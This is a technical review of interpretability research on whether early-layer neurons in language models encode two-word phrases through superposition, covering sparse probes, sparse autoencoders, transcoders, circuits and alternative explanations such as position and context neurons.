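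As researchers added neurons to the probes in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, the loss fell along a power law and then leveled off at a fairly sharp kink. They suggest that the kink may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase. Probes on neurons generally had a lower loss than probes on random mixtures.

However, the kink may be a poor measure of the code's size because the near misses are too easy to rule out. In an ideal shared code, one neuron would be enough for this task, since "social media" and "national security" would not activate it. Adding more neurons may help mostly by averaging out noise in their responses. Ruling out "prime factors" is a different task that could require more or fewer neurons.

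### Large weights and negative biases

The other evidence is the combination of large input weights and large negative biases in the early layers of the Pythia models. Gurnee and colleagues measured it by multiplying the length of each neuron's input weights by its bias. In the circle scheme described earlier, the product for $n$ features is

$$b\,\lVert w\rVert=-\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\big(1-\cos(2\pi/n)\big)^{3/2}}$$

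The product is about −0.5 for five features, −9.7 for ten and −11,400 for 100. (The formula printed in the paper gives only the bias, which follows the same trend.) As features crowd together, larger weights are needed to amplify the small differences between them, and a more negative bias to suppress all but the correct one.

Similar reasoning applies to a GELU neuron that detects a two-word phrase. Suppose the phrase gives an input of 2, either word alone gives 1, and the bias is −1.5. After adding the bias, GELU turns 0.5 into about 0.35 for the phrase and −0.5 into about −0.15 for one word alone. The output for one word is therefore almost half as large as the output for the phrase, with the opposite sign. If the weights and the bias are five times larger, the outputs are about 2.48 and −0.02, so the output for one word is negligible compared with the output for the phrase.

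Gurnee and colleagues take the early-layer pattern as a sign of heavy sharing, but they acknowledge that something else could explain the weights. One possible explanation is phrase detection itself. A neuron dedicated to "social security" would also have to not respond to "social media", and the same large weights and negative bias would help with that.

Later results from Gurnee and colleagues add to this doubt. In their 2024 study, universal neurons in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M typically had both large weights and a large negative bias. These neurons are more likely than others to have a single clear meaning. The study compared them with other neurons in the same layer, so it doesn't explain why early layers stand out, but it shows that the combination of large weights and a large negative bias is not specific to shared neurons.

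Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found the opposite pattern in a toy model. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, they trained small networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from 64 inputs. The neurons that responded to one feature had moderately negative biases, while the most mixed neurons had positive ones. These mixed neurons fired for most of the features, and about eight features were present at a time, so they are a poor match for neurons that respond to rare phrases. Still, researchers can't identify superposition from a negative bias unless they know what kind of mixing to expect.

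### Prefixes, suffixes and model size

Sparse probes didn't work for every feature. Besides the prefixes and suffixes mentioned earlier, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a small set of neurons that distinguishes true statements from false ones. Their probe's accuracy kept rising until it used about 1,024 neurons, reaching 90% in the best layer.

These failures make the phrase result more convincing, because they show that a few neurons can't predict every property. They also limit how far the result applies, since the study's evidence for sparse codes in early layers concerns combinations of tokens, and many properties of single tokens may have no such code. The phrase result therefore can't explain mixed responses in Pythia's first MLP layer.

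The effect of model size is harder to fit with the theory. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on 1 to 256 neurons in each model and compared the best layers. Larger models needed fewer neurons to represent programming languages and facts about people, but the results for compound words hardly changed, even though the largest model has about 43 times as many neurons as the smallest. If a shortage of neurons causes sharing, we might expect some compound words to get their own neurons as models grow.

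The phrases are also among the most common word pairs in the text. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, the most important features were the first to get dedicated neurons, but the neurons Gurnee and colleagues found for these common phrases were mixed.

One possible explanation is that larger models detect more phrases, so competition for neurons stays about the same. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that even small models learn common features such as these phrases, and that larger models use their extra neurons for rarer features. Another possibility is that dedicated phrase neurons appear only in larger models. In OPT, the number of three-token sequences with a detector jumped at 30 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the largest Pythia model in the study. A third is that training favours shared codes even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own,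 as in the small network that Adler and colleagues examined. The first two explanations make the result compatible with superposition, but superposition would have been equally compatible with the phrases moving to dedicated neurons.

### Does the model read the phrase too?

A probe can detect a phrase even if the model never uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives three reasons why a successful probe is not evidence of a causal role. The probe may rely on something that merely accompanies the feature, later layers may not use the information, or a powerful probe may fit noise. A probe with three neurons has little capacity to fit noise, and testing it on new passages further reduces that concern, but using few neurons does not remove the other two problems.

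*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) suggests that a probe can rely on largely different features from those the model uses. It takes a probe that reads truth or falsehood from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and breaks it down into sparse autoencoder features. The features that mattered to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that mattered to the model's answers, judging by the model's gradients. Removing features that mattered to both changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. This probe reads a more abstract property than a two-word phrase, so the figures can't be carried over to early neurons.

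Gurnee and colleagues set some neurons to zero to test whether the models use them, but those neurons respond to broad contexts such as French text. Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% in Pythia 70M and by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. For the compound words, their evidence comes from activations, probes and weights. A direct test would remove the three neurons together and check whether the model becomes worse at predicting what follows "social security" but stays about as good at predicting what follows "national security".

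Another useful control would be to repeat the probes on an untrained model. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input can be read from networks with random weights. Three untrained neurons seem unlikely to separate "social security" as cleanly as the trained ones do, but the comparison would take little compute.

### Counting phrases and neurons

Superposition requires a layer to represent more features than it has neurons, and the study did not count that many features. Its 21 phrases would take up only 63 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer of Pythia 1B if each had three neurons to itself. The argument from people's names suggests that the full number of features is much larger, but it is based on what models probably know, not on a measurement of what one layer represents.

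Each neuron fires on unrelated phrases, so the neurons are polysemantic, and the three-neuron sum shows that polysemantic neurons can identify a phrase together. Shi and colleagues accept this as a distinctive result for early layers, but note that the study did not try to show that features outnumber neurons. They add that a phrase might still be a combination of finer features. To show directly that features outnumber neurons, a study would need to identify more phrases from one layer of Pythia 1B than the layer's 8,192 neurons, test each against unrelated phrases as well as near misses, and check that the detections don't all depend on a smaller set of underlying features.

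Later tests haven't reached that number. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested 1,500 phrases with similar near misses in newer gated models. They found that eight early-layer neurons separated a phrase better than one did, but a layer in the dense models they tested has more than 9,000 neurons.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used sparse probing to study mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs and sends each token to only a few of them. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and programming languages but no compound words. In the mixture-of-experts models, probing one neuron often worked almost as well as probing many, whereas ordinary models needed more neurons. They conclude that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic.

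That conclusion calls for caution, because the single neurons in the compound-word study also had excellent scores until Gurnee and colleagues checked them on unrelated text. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens sent to it, which removes many inputs that might have revealed mixed responses. They then reported the best expert for each concept, which gives models with more experts more chances to produce a good neuron.

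## Do learned features describe early layers better than neurons do?

A sparse probe can only test for phrases that a researcher thought to include. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need phrases chosen in advance, because it learns a set of features and rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of them. It has more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active on any one token. If early neurons encode phrases jointly, these features should be easier to interpret than individual neurons.

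### How a layer's activity becomes a longer list

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues approximate the vector $x$ of a layer's activations as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(e_i\cdot(x-b)+c_i\big)$$

Each feature $i$ has an activation $f_i(x)$ and a direction $d_i$ of length 1 across the neurons. The weights $e_i$ and the bias $c_i$ determine when the feature fires. The training loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations.

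Three of the made-up neurons in the previous section each had an activation of 3 on "social security". Describing this pattern with one feature per neuron takes a total activation of 9. A single feature that points equally along all three neurons needs an activation of only √27, or about 5.2, so the penalty favours the single feature.

The penalty would favour this feature even if no later layer used the three neurons together. An autoencoder learns from the statistics of the activations, so some of its features may describe patterns in the text that the model doesn't use.

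A transcoder imitates the MLP layer instead. It takes the same input from the residual stream and is trained to produce the same output, again using many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has input weights and output weights, as a neuron does, so researchers can check whether a feature duplicates one of the layer's neurons. Two common designs are TopK transcoders, which keep only the $k$ most active features on each token, and JumpReLU transcoders, which set a feature to zero when it is below its own learned threshold.

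### A model with one layer

Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team mostly studied one with 4,096.

One of its features fires on Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. No single neuron responds this selectively to Arabic script, which appears only once in the top 20 examples for all 512 neurons. The feature has weights of magnitude at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. It is natural for languages to share a neuron because two languages rarely occur at the same position. Subtracting the feature from the layer's activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text,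 so the model does use this information.

The advantage also held for less carefully chosen features. One researcher rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning he couldn't guess what the neuron represented. The median for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

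Some of this could reflect the text more than the model. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an autoencoder on the resulting model. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "nature", and the team could make little sense of the rest. A clean single-token feature in an early layer is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about the token. Features for a token in a particular context are better evidence, and the trained model had many of them, including over a hundred for "the" in one autoencoder.

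A one-layer model is an imperfect guide to the first quarter of a deep model's layers because its only layer is also its last. The same neurons have to recognise phrases and directly predict the next token.

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on a one-layer GELU model with 2,048 neurons and measured how widely each feature spread over them. He squared the entries in each feature's direction, one per neuron, and calculated how much of the total came from the largest entries. After he excluded features that almost never fired, about 4% of the rest depended mainly on one neuron and another 4% on two to ten. The remaining 92% were dense, with less than 35% of the total coming from their ten largest entries.

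This is compatible with the phrase probes needing only a few neurons, because a feature can affect many neurons and still be easily detectable from a few of them. If "social security" raised the activations of 100 neurons, a probe might need only the three with the clearest responses.

Nanda also acknowledges that noise in the autoencoder could make a sparse feature look dense. Suppose a feature consists of three equal weights of 0.58, and training adds random errors of about 0.035 on every neuron. Each error is about a sixteenth of the size of a true weight, but there are 2,048 neurons. The ten largest weights then account for only about 31% of the sum of squared weights, so the feature counts as dense.

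Some of the spread may also have no effect on the model. The 2,048 neurons write into a stream with 512 dimensions, so changes along three quarters of the dimensions of activation space don't change the layer's output. But almost all features had more uneven weights than a random direction, which suggests that individual neurons still matter.

### Circuits built from neurons

Researchers often use learned features to trace circuits, the small parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues tested whether neurons would work as well. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which it should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the neurons with the highest estimates and set the others to their average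 activations.

A circuit of about 200 neurons was enough to preserve the preference almost completely, and circuits of autoencoder features were about the same size. Earlier work had treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as neurons. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special status, and circuits built from them needed about 100 times as many units.

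The benchmark pools all 32 layers, so it doesn't show how early layers compare. The closest evidence is a circuit for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The team found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. Eight of the 23 are in the first quarter of the model. Two of these eight, in layers 0 and 5, make up the group labelled "Dallas", and scaling that group's activations changed the model's top answer. But according to their automatic descriptions, the first responds primarily to Houston and the second to various places in Texas, so neither seems specific to Dallas.

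A circuit can be small even if its neurons respond to several unrelated phrases. If a "Dallas" neuron also fires on "prime factors", the second response doesn't matter for a prompt that doesn't mention prime factors. If each phrase were represented by three such neurons instead of one dedicated neuron, the circuit would grow by only two neurons per phrase in the prompt. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons that were active in every dataset they studied. Four of these were in the first quarter of the model, so the circuits leave out some of the least selective early neurons.

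### Neurons in disguise

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared learned features with neurons directly, using 13 publicly available transcoders. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output weights both point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. (The models are gated, so each neuron counts as two units, one for each sign of its activation.)

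In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the share of active features that match a neuron rises from near zero in the earliest layers to over half by the middle of the model. Averages over the two halves of each model show how much this varies:

| Transcoder | First half of the layers | Second half of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, about 47 active features per token | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B, about 154 active features per token | 41% | 59% |
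| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

The share rises with depth in 11 of the 13 transcoders. However, the first two rows describe the same model, and the share for its first half nearly doubles when the transcoder has more active features. The number of matches therefore depends on the transcoder as well as on the neurons.

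In the lower layers, a feature and a neuron can have closely matching output weights without reliably firing together. Shabalin and Piotrowski took pairs chosen for such a match and measured how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the feature fires, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.91 in layer 5 and 0.56 in layer 10, compared with at least 0.98 in the layers they sampled from layer 20 on. They had only about 35 pairs per layer.

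The researchers think early matches may be scarce because early neurons are more mixed and so make worse targets for a transcoder. This would fit the heavy sharing that Gurnee and colleagues inferred from the Pythia models.

Another explanation is that transcoders overlook some neurons. In a separate experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new MLP layer, with the same design and number of neurons, to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. Only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match in the new layer. When the new layer had a quarter as many neurons, the share fell to 6.3%. Neurons with a low average squared activation were the most likely to be missing. A neuron that detects one rare word is inactive almost all the time, so a transcoder might miss it even if it responds to nothing else.

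### 1,500 phrases

Learned features have their clearest advantage over neurons on phrases in the early layers. On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature on average in every model tested. The transcoders consistently did better only on the tasks from the 2023 phrase study.

This led Shabalin and Piotrowski to the test with 1,500 phrases mentioned earlier. They took the phrases from a billion tokens of web text. Each phrase occurs at least 3,000 times, and its words appear together far more often than chance would predict. For every phrase, the researchers gathered 1,600 passages that end with it and 1,600 near misses, again half with each word. They then tested layers 0 to 5 in two ways:

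- The AUC is the probability that a random passage with the phrase gets a higher score than a random near miss. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
- The match rate is based on the best single neuron or feature for each phrase. It is the share of phrases for which the text that activates this unit most strongly contains the phrase.

The AUC columns below give the range over the six layers.

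| Units | AUC with one unit | AUC with eight units | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in routed experts | 0.873–0.957 | 0.957–0.997 | 20.1% |

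Shabalin and Piotrowski also report a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons, but don't state how many neurons this covers. The figure is similar to Gemma 3 4B's scores for eight neurons and well above its scores for one.

A neuron can have a high AUC and still fail the match test because the AUC is measured only against near misses, as in the 2023 study, while the match test includes unrelated phrases. In the made-up example, neuron A separates "social security" from "national security" perfectly, but it activates most strongly on "prime factors".

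A unit that responded only to the second word of a phrase would have an AUC of 0.75, because it would rank the phrase above near misses that lack the word and level with those that contain it. The best single neurons in Gemma 3 4B have a higher average AUC, so they carry some information about the combination or its context.

Gemma 3 4B had no matches among the 1,500 phrases, which is fewer than moderate sharing would produce. If each neuron responded equally strongly to 30 phrases, its top example would contain the right phrase about one time in 30, giving about 50 matches. Either several hundred phrases share each of these neurons, or the neurons respond most strongly to something else. The second is realistic, since a German word fragment dominated the top examples for neuron 111 in Pythia 70M.

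The transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has 262,144 features per layer, over 25 times the number of neurons, so it could have many more separate phrase features. Whether it does depends on how it was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, a plain TopK transcoder had a match rate of only 2.6%. The 21.7% in the table is for a version whose training also required shorter lists of features to work by themselves. The two transcoders had similar AUCs and described the same model, so the match rate doesn't measure how many phrases the model represents.

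Neurons may also respond more selectively when a layer has more of them. Each layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 128 routed experts with 704 neurons each, or about 90,000 neurons. Superposition would predict that features share neurons less when there are so many, and a match rate of 20.1% fits that prediction. But each token goes to only eight of these experts, and this routing alone would remove many unrelated phrases from a neuron's top examples, so the same caution applies here as to the results of Herbst and colleagues.

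A shared code, in which several mixed neurons together identify a phrase, would explain all these findings. Eight such neurons together have a high AUC, though none of them responds most strongly to the phrase. A transcoder has enough features to give the phrase its own, and that feature matches no single neuron because it represents a combination of them. Circuits stay small because a prompt contains only a few phrases. However, a phrase feature could also be a product of the transcoder's training, with no counterpart in the model.

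### Do the learned features belong to the model?

Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the model represents the phrase features. They found several signs, mostly in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, that features without a matching neuron can be arbitrary.

If a feature reflects something in the model, a second transcoder should learn it too. The researchers trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had 262,144 features, only about 20,400 (8%) had a close counterpart in the other, and 62% of those matched a neuron. Expanding the transcoders to a million features raised the number with a counterpart only to about 22,000.

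The JumpReLU transcoders were more consistent. About 67,000 of their 262,144 features had a counterpart, and only about 13,000 features matched a neuron. So at least 54,000 features were stable but did not match any single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. This matters for the phrase test because the Gemma 3 4B transcoder with the 75.6% match rate also uses JumpReLU, so the instability of TopK transcoders is only weak evidence against that transcoder's features.

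Many unmatched features had also changed little from their random starting point. In a TopK transcoder, the input weights of a typical unmatched feature had a cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting values. Two random directions in this model's 2,560-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about ±0.02. The features that matched neurons had a median similarity near zero, so training had completely changed their direction. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features in use had moved a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

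The researchers then initialized a TopK transcoder's input weights to the neurons' directions. The share of features whose input weights had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. So two very different lists of features can describe one layer about equally well, and a good reconstruction doesn't show which list is closer to what the model does.

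Reconstructing an MLP's output more accurately does not always preserve the model's predictions better. On Gemma 3 4B, transcoders reproduced the MLP output more accurately than a small set of the most active neurons did. But the neurons preserved the model's next-token predictions better once the researchers had trained a linear correction for the neurons' output.

One comparison covers all the layers, including the early ones. It measures how similar the transcoder's Jacobian is to the MLP layer's. The Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each output for a very small change in each input. At layer 22, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The transcoder features that matched neurons reached 0.3 by themselves, while the unmatched features reached only about 0.05. Unmatched features also contributed little in almost every other layer.

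That result is evidence against unmatched features in general, but it provides little evidence about phrases. The comparison used 64 passages of 128 tokens, or about 8,000 positions after dropping the first few in each. A phrase would have to occur about 125,000 times in a billion tokens to appear once, on average, in a sample that small, but the phrase test required only 3,000 occurrences. The Jacobian also describes only the response to tiny changes, while detecting "social security" requires responding to a large one, such as replacing "national" with "social".

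The tests of random starts and starting weights would need to be repeated in layers 0 to 5, where few features match a neuron and phrases matter most. It would also help to break the phrase features down into neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did at layer 22 for a feature that fires only on "red". The closest neuron also fires on "transparent", and another fires on many colour words. A weighted sum of four neurons' output weights had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with those of the feature, compared with 0.58 for the closest neuron alone. If early phrase features also broke down into a few mixed neurons, and did so in transcoders with different random starts, that would be evidence for a shared code, and the test wouldn't need a list of phrases chosen in advance.

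## What else could make a neuron's responses look mixed?

The tokens that activate an early-layer neuron might seem unrelated for reasons other than superposition. The neuron may respond to something other than the current token, the tokens may have something in common that nobody has noticed, or training may have combined features in one neuron when they could have had separate ones. Each explanation makes a prediction that superposition doesn't, but researchers have tested few of these predictions in early layers.

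### Position, previous token and context

A neuron can have one clear meaning, such as position in the text, and still look polysemantic to someone who lists the tokens that fire it. For example, a neuron that fires at positions 200 to 300 of any text, whatever the words are, might fire on "river", ";" and "the".

Voita and colleagues found neurons like this in OPT by measuring the mutual information between firing and position:

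$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[f_t\log\frac{f_t}{f}+(1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\Big]$$

Here $f_t$ is how often the neuron fires at position $t$, and $f$ is its average over all $T$ = 2,048 positions. With natural logarithms, a neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69. One that fires 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second scores 0.02, which is below their cutoff of 0.05.

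In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter OPT model, ten neurons switch on and off repeatedly as the position increases. Their patterns are shifted copies of each other, and all ten are needed to cover every position. Each neuron alone narrows the position only to a set of ranges, so the model needs several of them to narrow it further. Together they form a distributed code for position rather than for tokens. The larger OPT models have no oscillating neurons and mark position less precisely.

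Gurnee and colleagues found position neurons, which respond to where a token is in the text, mostly in layers 0 to 2 of GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 Medium and OPT both add a position vector to each token's embedding, but position neurons can form without one. Voita and colleagues trained a small OPT model without any position encoding, and it still developed neurons that fire only before or after a certain position. Pythia doesn't add a position vector to the embedding, but its later layers could still have position neurons.

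Other neurons respond to the previous token. One neuron in GPT-2 Medium fires almost only when the token before the current one contains a comma. Since "and", "which" and "2019" can all follow a comma, a list of the tokens it fires on would show no pattern. Gurnee and colleagues then repeated their single-word tests with every label shifted by one token, and found many more such neurons, most commonly in layers 4 to 6 of 24.

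First-layer neurons can also respond to the wider context. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of these in GPT-2 Small, almost entirely from the model's weights. Six of the attention heads in the first layer spread their attention broadly over the preceding text, and the content of the text affects this only weakly. Their combined effect on neuron $j$ is therefore close to a weighted sum,

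$$\sum_i p_i\,c_j(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ depends on the position of token $x_i$ and $c_j(x_i)$ is a fixed contribution from that token. After calibrating the method on a single text, Gibson could calculate the contribution of every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that the text did not contain.

Neuron 704 gets positive contributions from "favour", "London" and "NHS", and negative ones from "favor", "Texas" and "mom". It seems to separate Commonwealth from American English. Gibson calculated these contributions with "the" as the current token, so the neuron's response to "the" depends on the words around it. The tokens it responds to most strongly could include any word that occurs in British text.

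Gibson interpreted the neurons by reading the tokens with the largest contributions, but the most extreme examples can be misleading. The neurons also receive the current token directly, so they may respond to particular words as well as to the context.

A researcher can check for all three kinds of neuron by swapping the current token while keeping its position and the preceding text the same. A neuron that tracks position, the previous token or the context will mostly keep firing. A neuron that responds to several phrases will stop, unless the swap produces another of those phrases. None of these explanations can account for mixed responses in Pythia's first MLP layer, which receives only the current token.

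### Rotated features

Neurons can also look mixed when a layer has enough of them for each feature to have its own. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes a layer with as many neurons as features, where the features' directions don't line up with the neurons.

For example, suppose French text produces the activations (1, 1) in two gated neurons and computer code produces (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but half the sum of the activations is 1 for French and 0 for code, and half the difference is 0 for French and 1 for code. If a text contains both, the activations add up to (2, 0), so half the sum and half the difference are both 1. The features don't interfere because they are at right angles. Olah calls this a trivial kind of distributed representation and sets it aside, since rotating the features doesn't change the geometry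 between them.

An exact rotation like this is harder with ReLU neurons because their activations are never negative. If two features each activate a ReLU layer by themselves, the dot product of the two patterns sums terms that are all zero or positive, so it can only be zero if no neuron fires for both features. In OPT, then, features that share a neuron can't produce patterns at right angles. The patterns can still be fully separable, like (2, 1) and (1, 2) for "seven" and "river" in the opening example of a code without superposition. GELU activations dip only slightly below zero, so nearly the same restriction applies to GPT-2 and Pythia.

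*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests that training may leave features out of line with the neurons because the nonlinearity favours alignment too weakly. Alignment matters most when two features are present together. Rare features hardly ever are, so random variation in training may outweigh the small benefit of aligning them. The post describes imperfect solutions of this kind as one of the most likely alternatives to superposition.

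The evidence from early layers rules out only the extreme case, in which training rotates the features of a whole layer at random. Single neurons in Pythia 1B predicted phrases better than random mixtures of neurons did, which would not have happened under such a rotation. Training could still have mixed features within small groups of neurons, and the phrase probes could hardly distinguish this from superposition. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features rather than by the responses of neurons.

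Features that occur together would better distinguish rotated features from superposition. If the features are rotated and their activations add linearly, a linear readout stays accurate however many are present, whereas in superposition each additional feature adds some error. Two-token phrases never occur together, so the test would have to pair a phrase with another kind of feature, such as a capital letter.

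### Unions and compositions

A neuron may fire on many different tokens because its feature covers them all. For example, a neuron for athletes would look mixed to someone testing separately for baseball players, basketball players and footballers, as would a neuron for baseball players to someone who listed surnames.

While studying how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a baseball neuron in layer 5 of the 32-layer model. The neuron separated baseball players from other athletes with an AUC of 0.893. Fixing it at its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the model uses the neuron.

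The team also had a way to tell whether a neuron combines its inputs with an AND or an OR. Let $A$ mean that the first name is "Michael" and $B$ that the surname is "Jordan". With $E$ for the neuron's average activation in each case, the measure is

$$E(A,B)-E(\text{not }A,B)-E(A,\text{not }B)+E(\text{not }A,\text{not }B)$$

A neuron that fires only when both names are present scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. One that fires for either name scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and one that adds up the evidence scores 0. The team applied this to neurons in layers 2 to 6 that directly affect the model's answer about the sport. In the median case, the neuron's own GELU produced only about 23% of the AND. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers had combined the two names. Many of these neurons may therefore collect names that earlier layers have recognised, as a neuron for a union would.

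Even the baseball neuron isn't purely a union. On Wikipedia text, it also fired on "External" in "External links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The team didn't investigate this in detail, so it's unclear how much of the neuron's activity is unrelated to baseball.

Composition can also make a neuron look mixed. In Thorpe's coloured-shape example, the "green" neuron fires on green squares, circles and triangles. Tokens combine properties too, so a neuron for capitalised words would fire on "Paris", "The" and "Monday". These responses would look odd only if we expected a neuron for each word.

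Olah argues that composition leaves less room for superposition. A layer with $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ possible patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, the layer needs $2^n$ patterns, so $n$ can't be larger than $m$. If only one feature occurs at a time, the layer needs just one pattern per feature, so it could represent up to $2^m$ features.

A code can combine the two strategies when some features exclude each other. One of Thorpe's codes represents each colour with a combination of neurons from one group and each shape with a combination from another. The colours can share neurons because each object has only one colour. Four neurons form six pairs, so with one pair per colour or shape, eight neurons could represent six colours and six shapes. A code with one neuron per colour or shape would need twelve.

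A researcher can distinguish a union from superposition by testing the neuron on members of the proposed category that weren't used to form the hypothesis. A neuron for baseball players should also fire on players outside the original sample. If it only happens to respond to several unrelated names, it should fire on new baseball players no more often than on other athletes.

### A shared property nobody has named

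The word pieces "pract", "foc", "recogn" and "emphas" are among the largest positive contributors to Gibson's neuron for Commonwealth English, presumably because they begin British spellings such as "practise" and "recognise". Someone who saw only the word pieces could easily think they were a random list and conclude that the neuron is polysemantic.

The baseball neuron's response to "goal" may be a similar case. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post pointed out that the neuron also counts against American football, and that "goal" suggests soccer instead. However, this doesn't explain the neuron's response to "External links".

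GPT-2's alphabet neurons respond to a letter and to tokens that begin with it, so they would also look mixed to anyone who searched only for shared meanings. Gurnee and colleagues developed several hundred automated tests to catch cases like this, covering grammar and simple properties such as whether a token contains a digit.

Trying so many properties creates a risk of false matches. If 30% of all tokens have some property, there is a 0.24% chance that five random tokens will all have it. Someone who tries 400 such properties can expect about one of them to fit by chance. Researchers can guard against this by finding the property with some of the neuron's tokens and checking it on the rest of the vocabulary. If the neuron's tokens are unrelated, no simple property will predict which other tokens activate it.

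Sometimes the overlooked property is the word itself. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about both money and rivers looks polysemantic if the features are meanings, but not if they are words. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured the effect in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Using 407 words with several meanings, they compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. They summarised the average similarities $S$ in a ratio:

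$$R=\frac{S_{\text{word only}}-S_{\text{meaning only}}}{S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{neither}}}$$

A positive ratio means that sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. The ratio was positive in all nine models. In the smallest GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth, so word form matters most in the early layers, where the model has done little of the processing that determines which meaning applies.

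Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the MLP neurons don't just inherit this effect from the embeddings, but their own figures make that doubtful for GPT-2. The same ratio calculated from token embeddings was between 0.71 and 0.88, about as high as in GPT-2's early MLP layers and well above its later ones.

Word form also explains only some of the apparent polysemanticity. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for it in GPT-2, about 10% of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic were no longer flagged. They consider this figure a lower bound. But the correction concerns single words with several meanings, so it can't explain why a neuron would fire on "river", "seven" and ";".

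### Two signs in gated neurons

In a gated neuron's activation, $\text{Swish}(g)\cdot u$, the inputs $g$ and $u$ can each be positive or negative. This gives four kinds of response:

| Gate input $g$ | Other input $u$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 |

Each kind can occur on different text, so a single list of the neuron's strongest responses may mix several patterns. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that lists examples of each kind separately. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and re-examined the last-layer neuron that can reinforce "again". In 67.7% of cases, its gate input was positive and its other input negative, and the strongest of these activations usually came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both inputs were negative in only 17.3% of cases, and the largest of these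 activations came where "again" was a plausible next word. They saw no obvious pattern in the other two combinations.

A conventional list would have missed the "again" cases. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so activations with a negative gate input tend to be small, and the top of the list consists of those with two positive inputs. Looking only at positive activations is also arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze pointed out in their earlier paper that reversing the signs of both the non-gate input weights and the output weights turns every positive activation into a negative one without changing the neuron's effect on the model.

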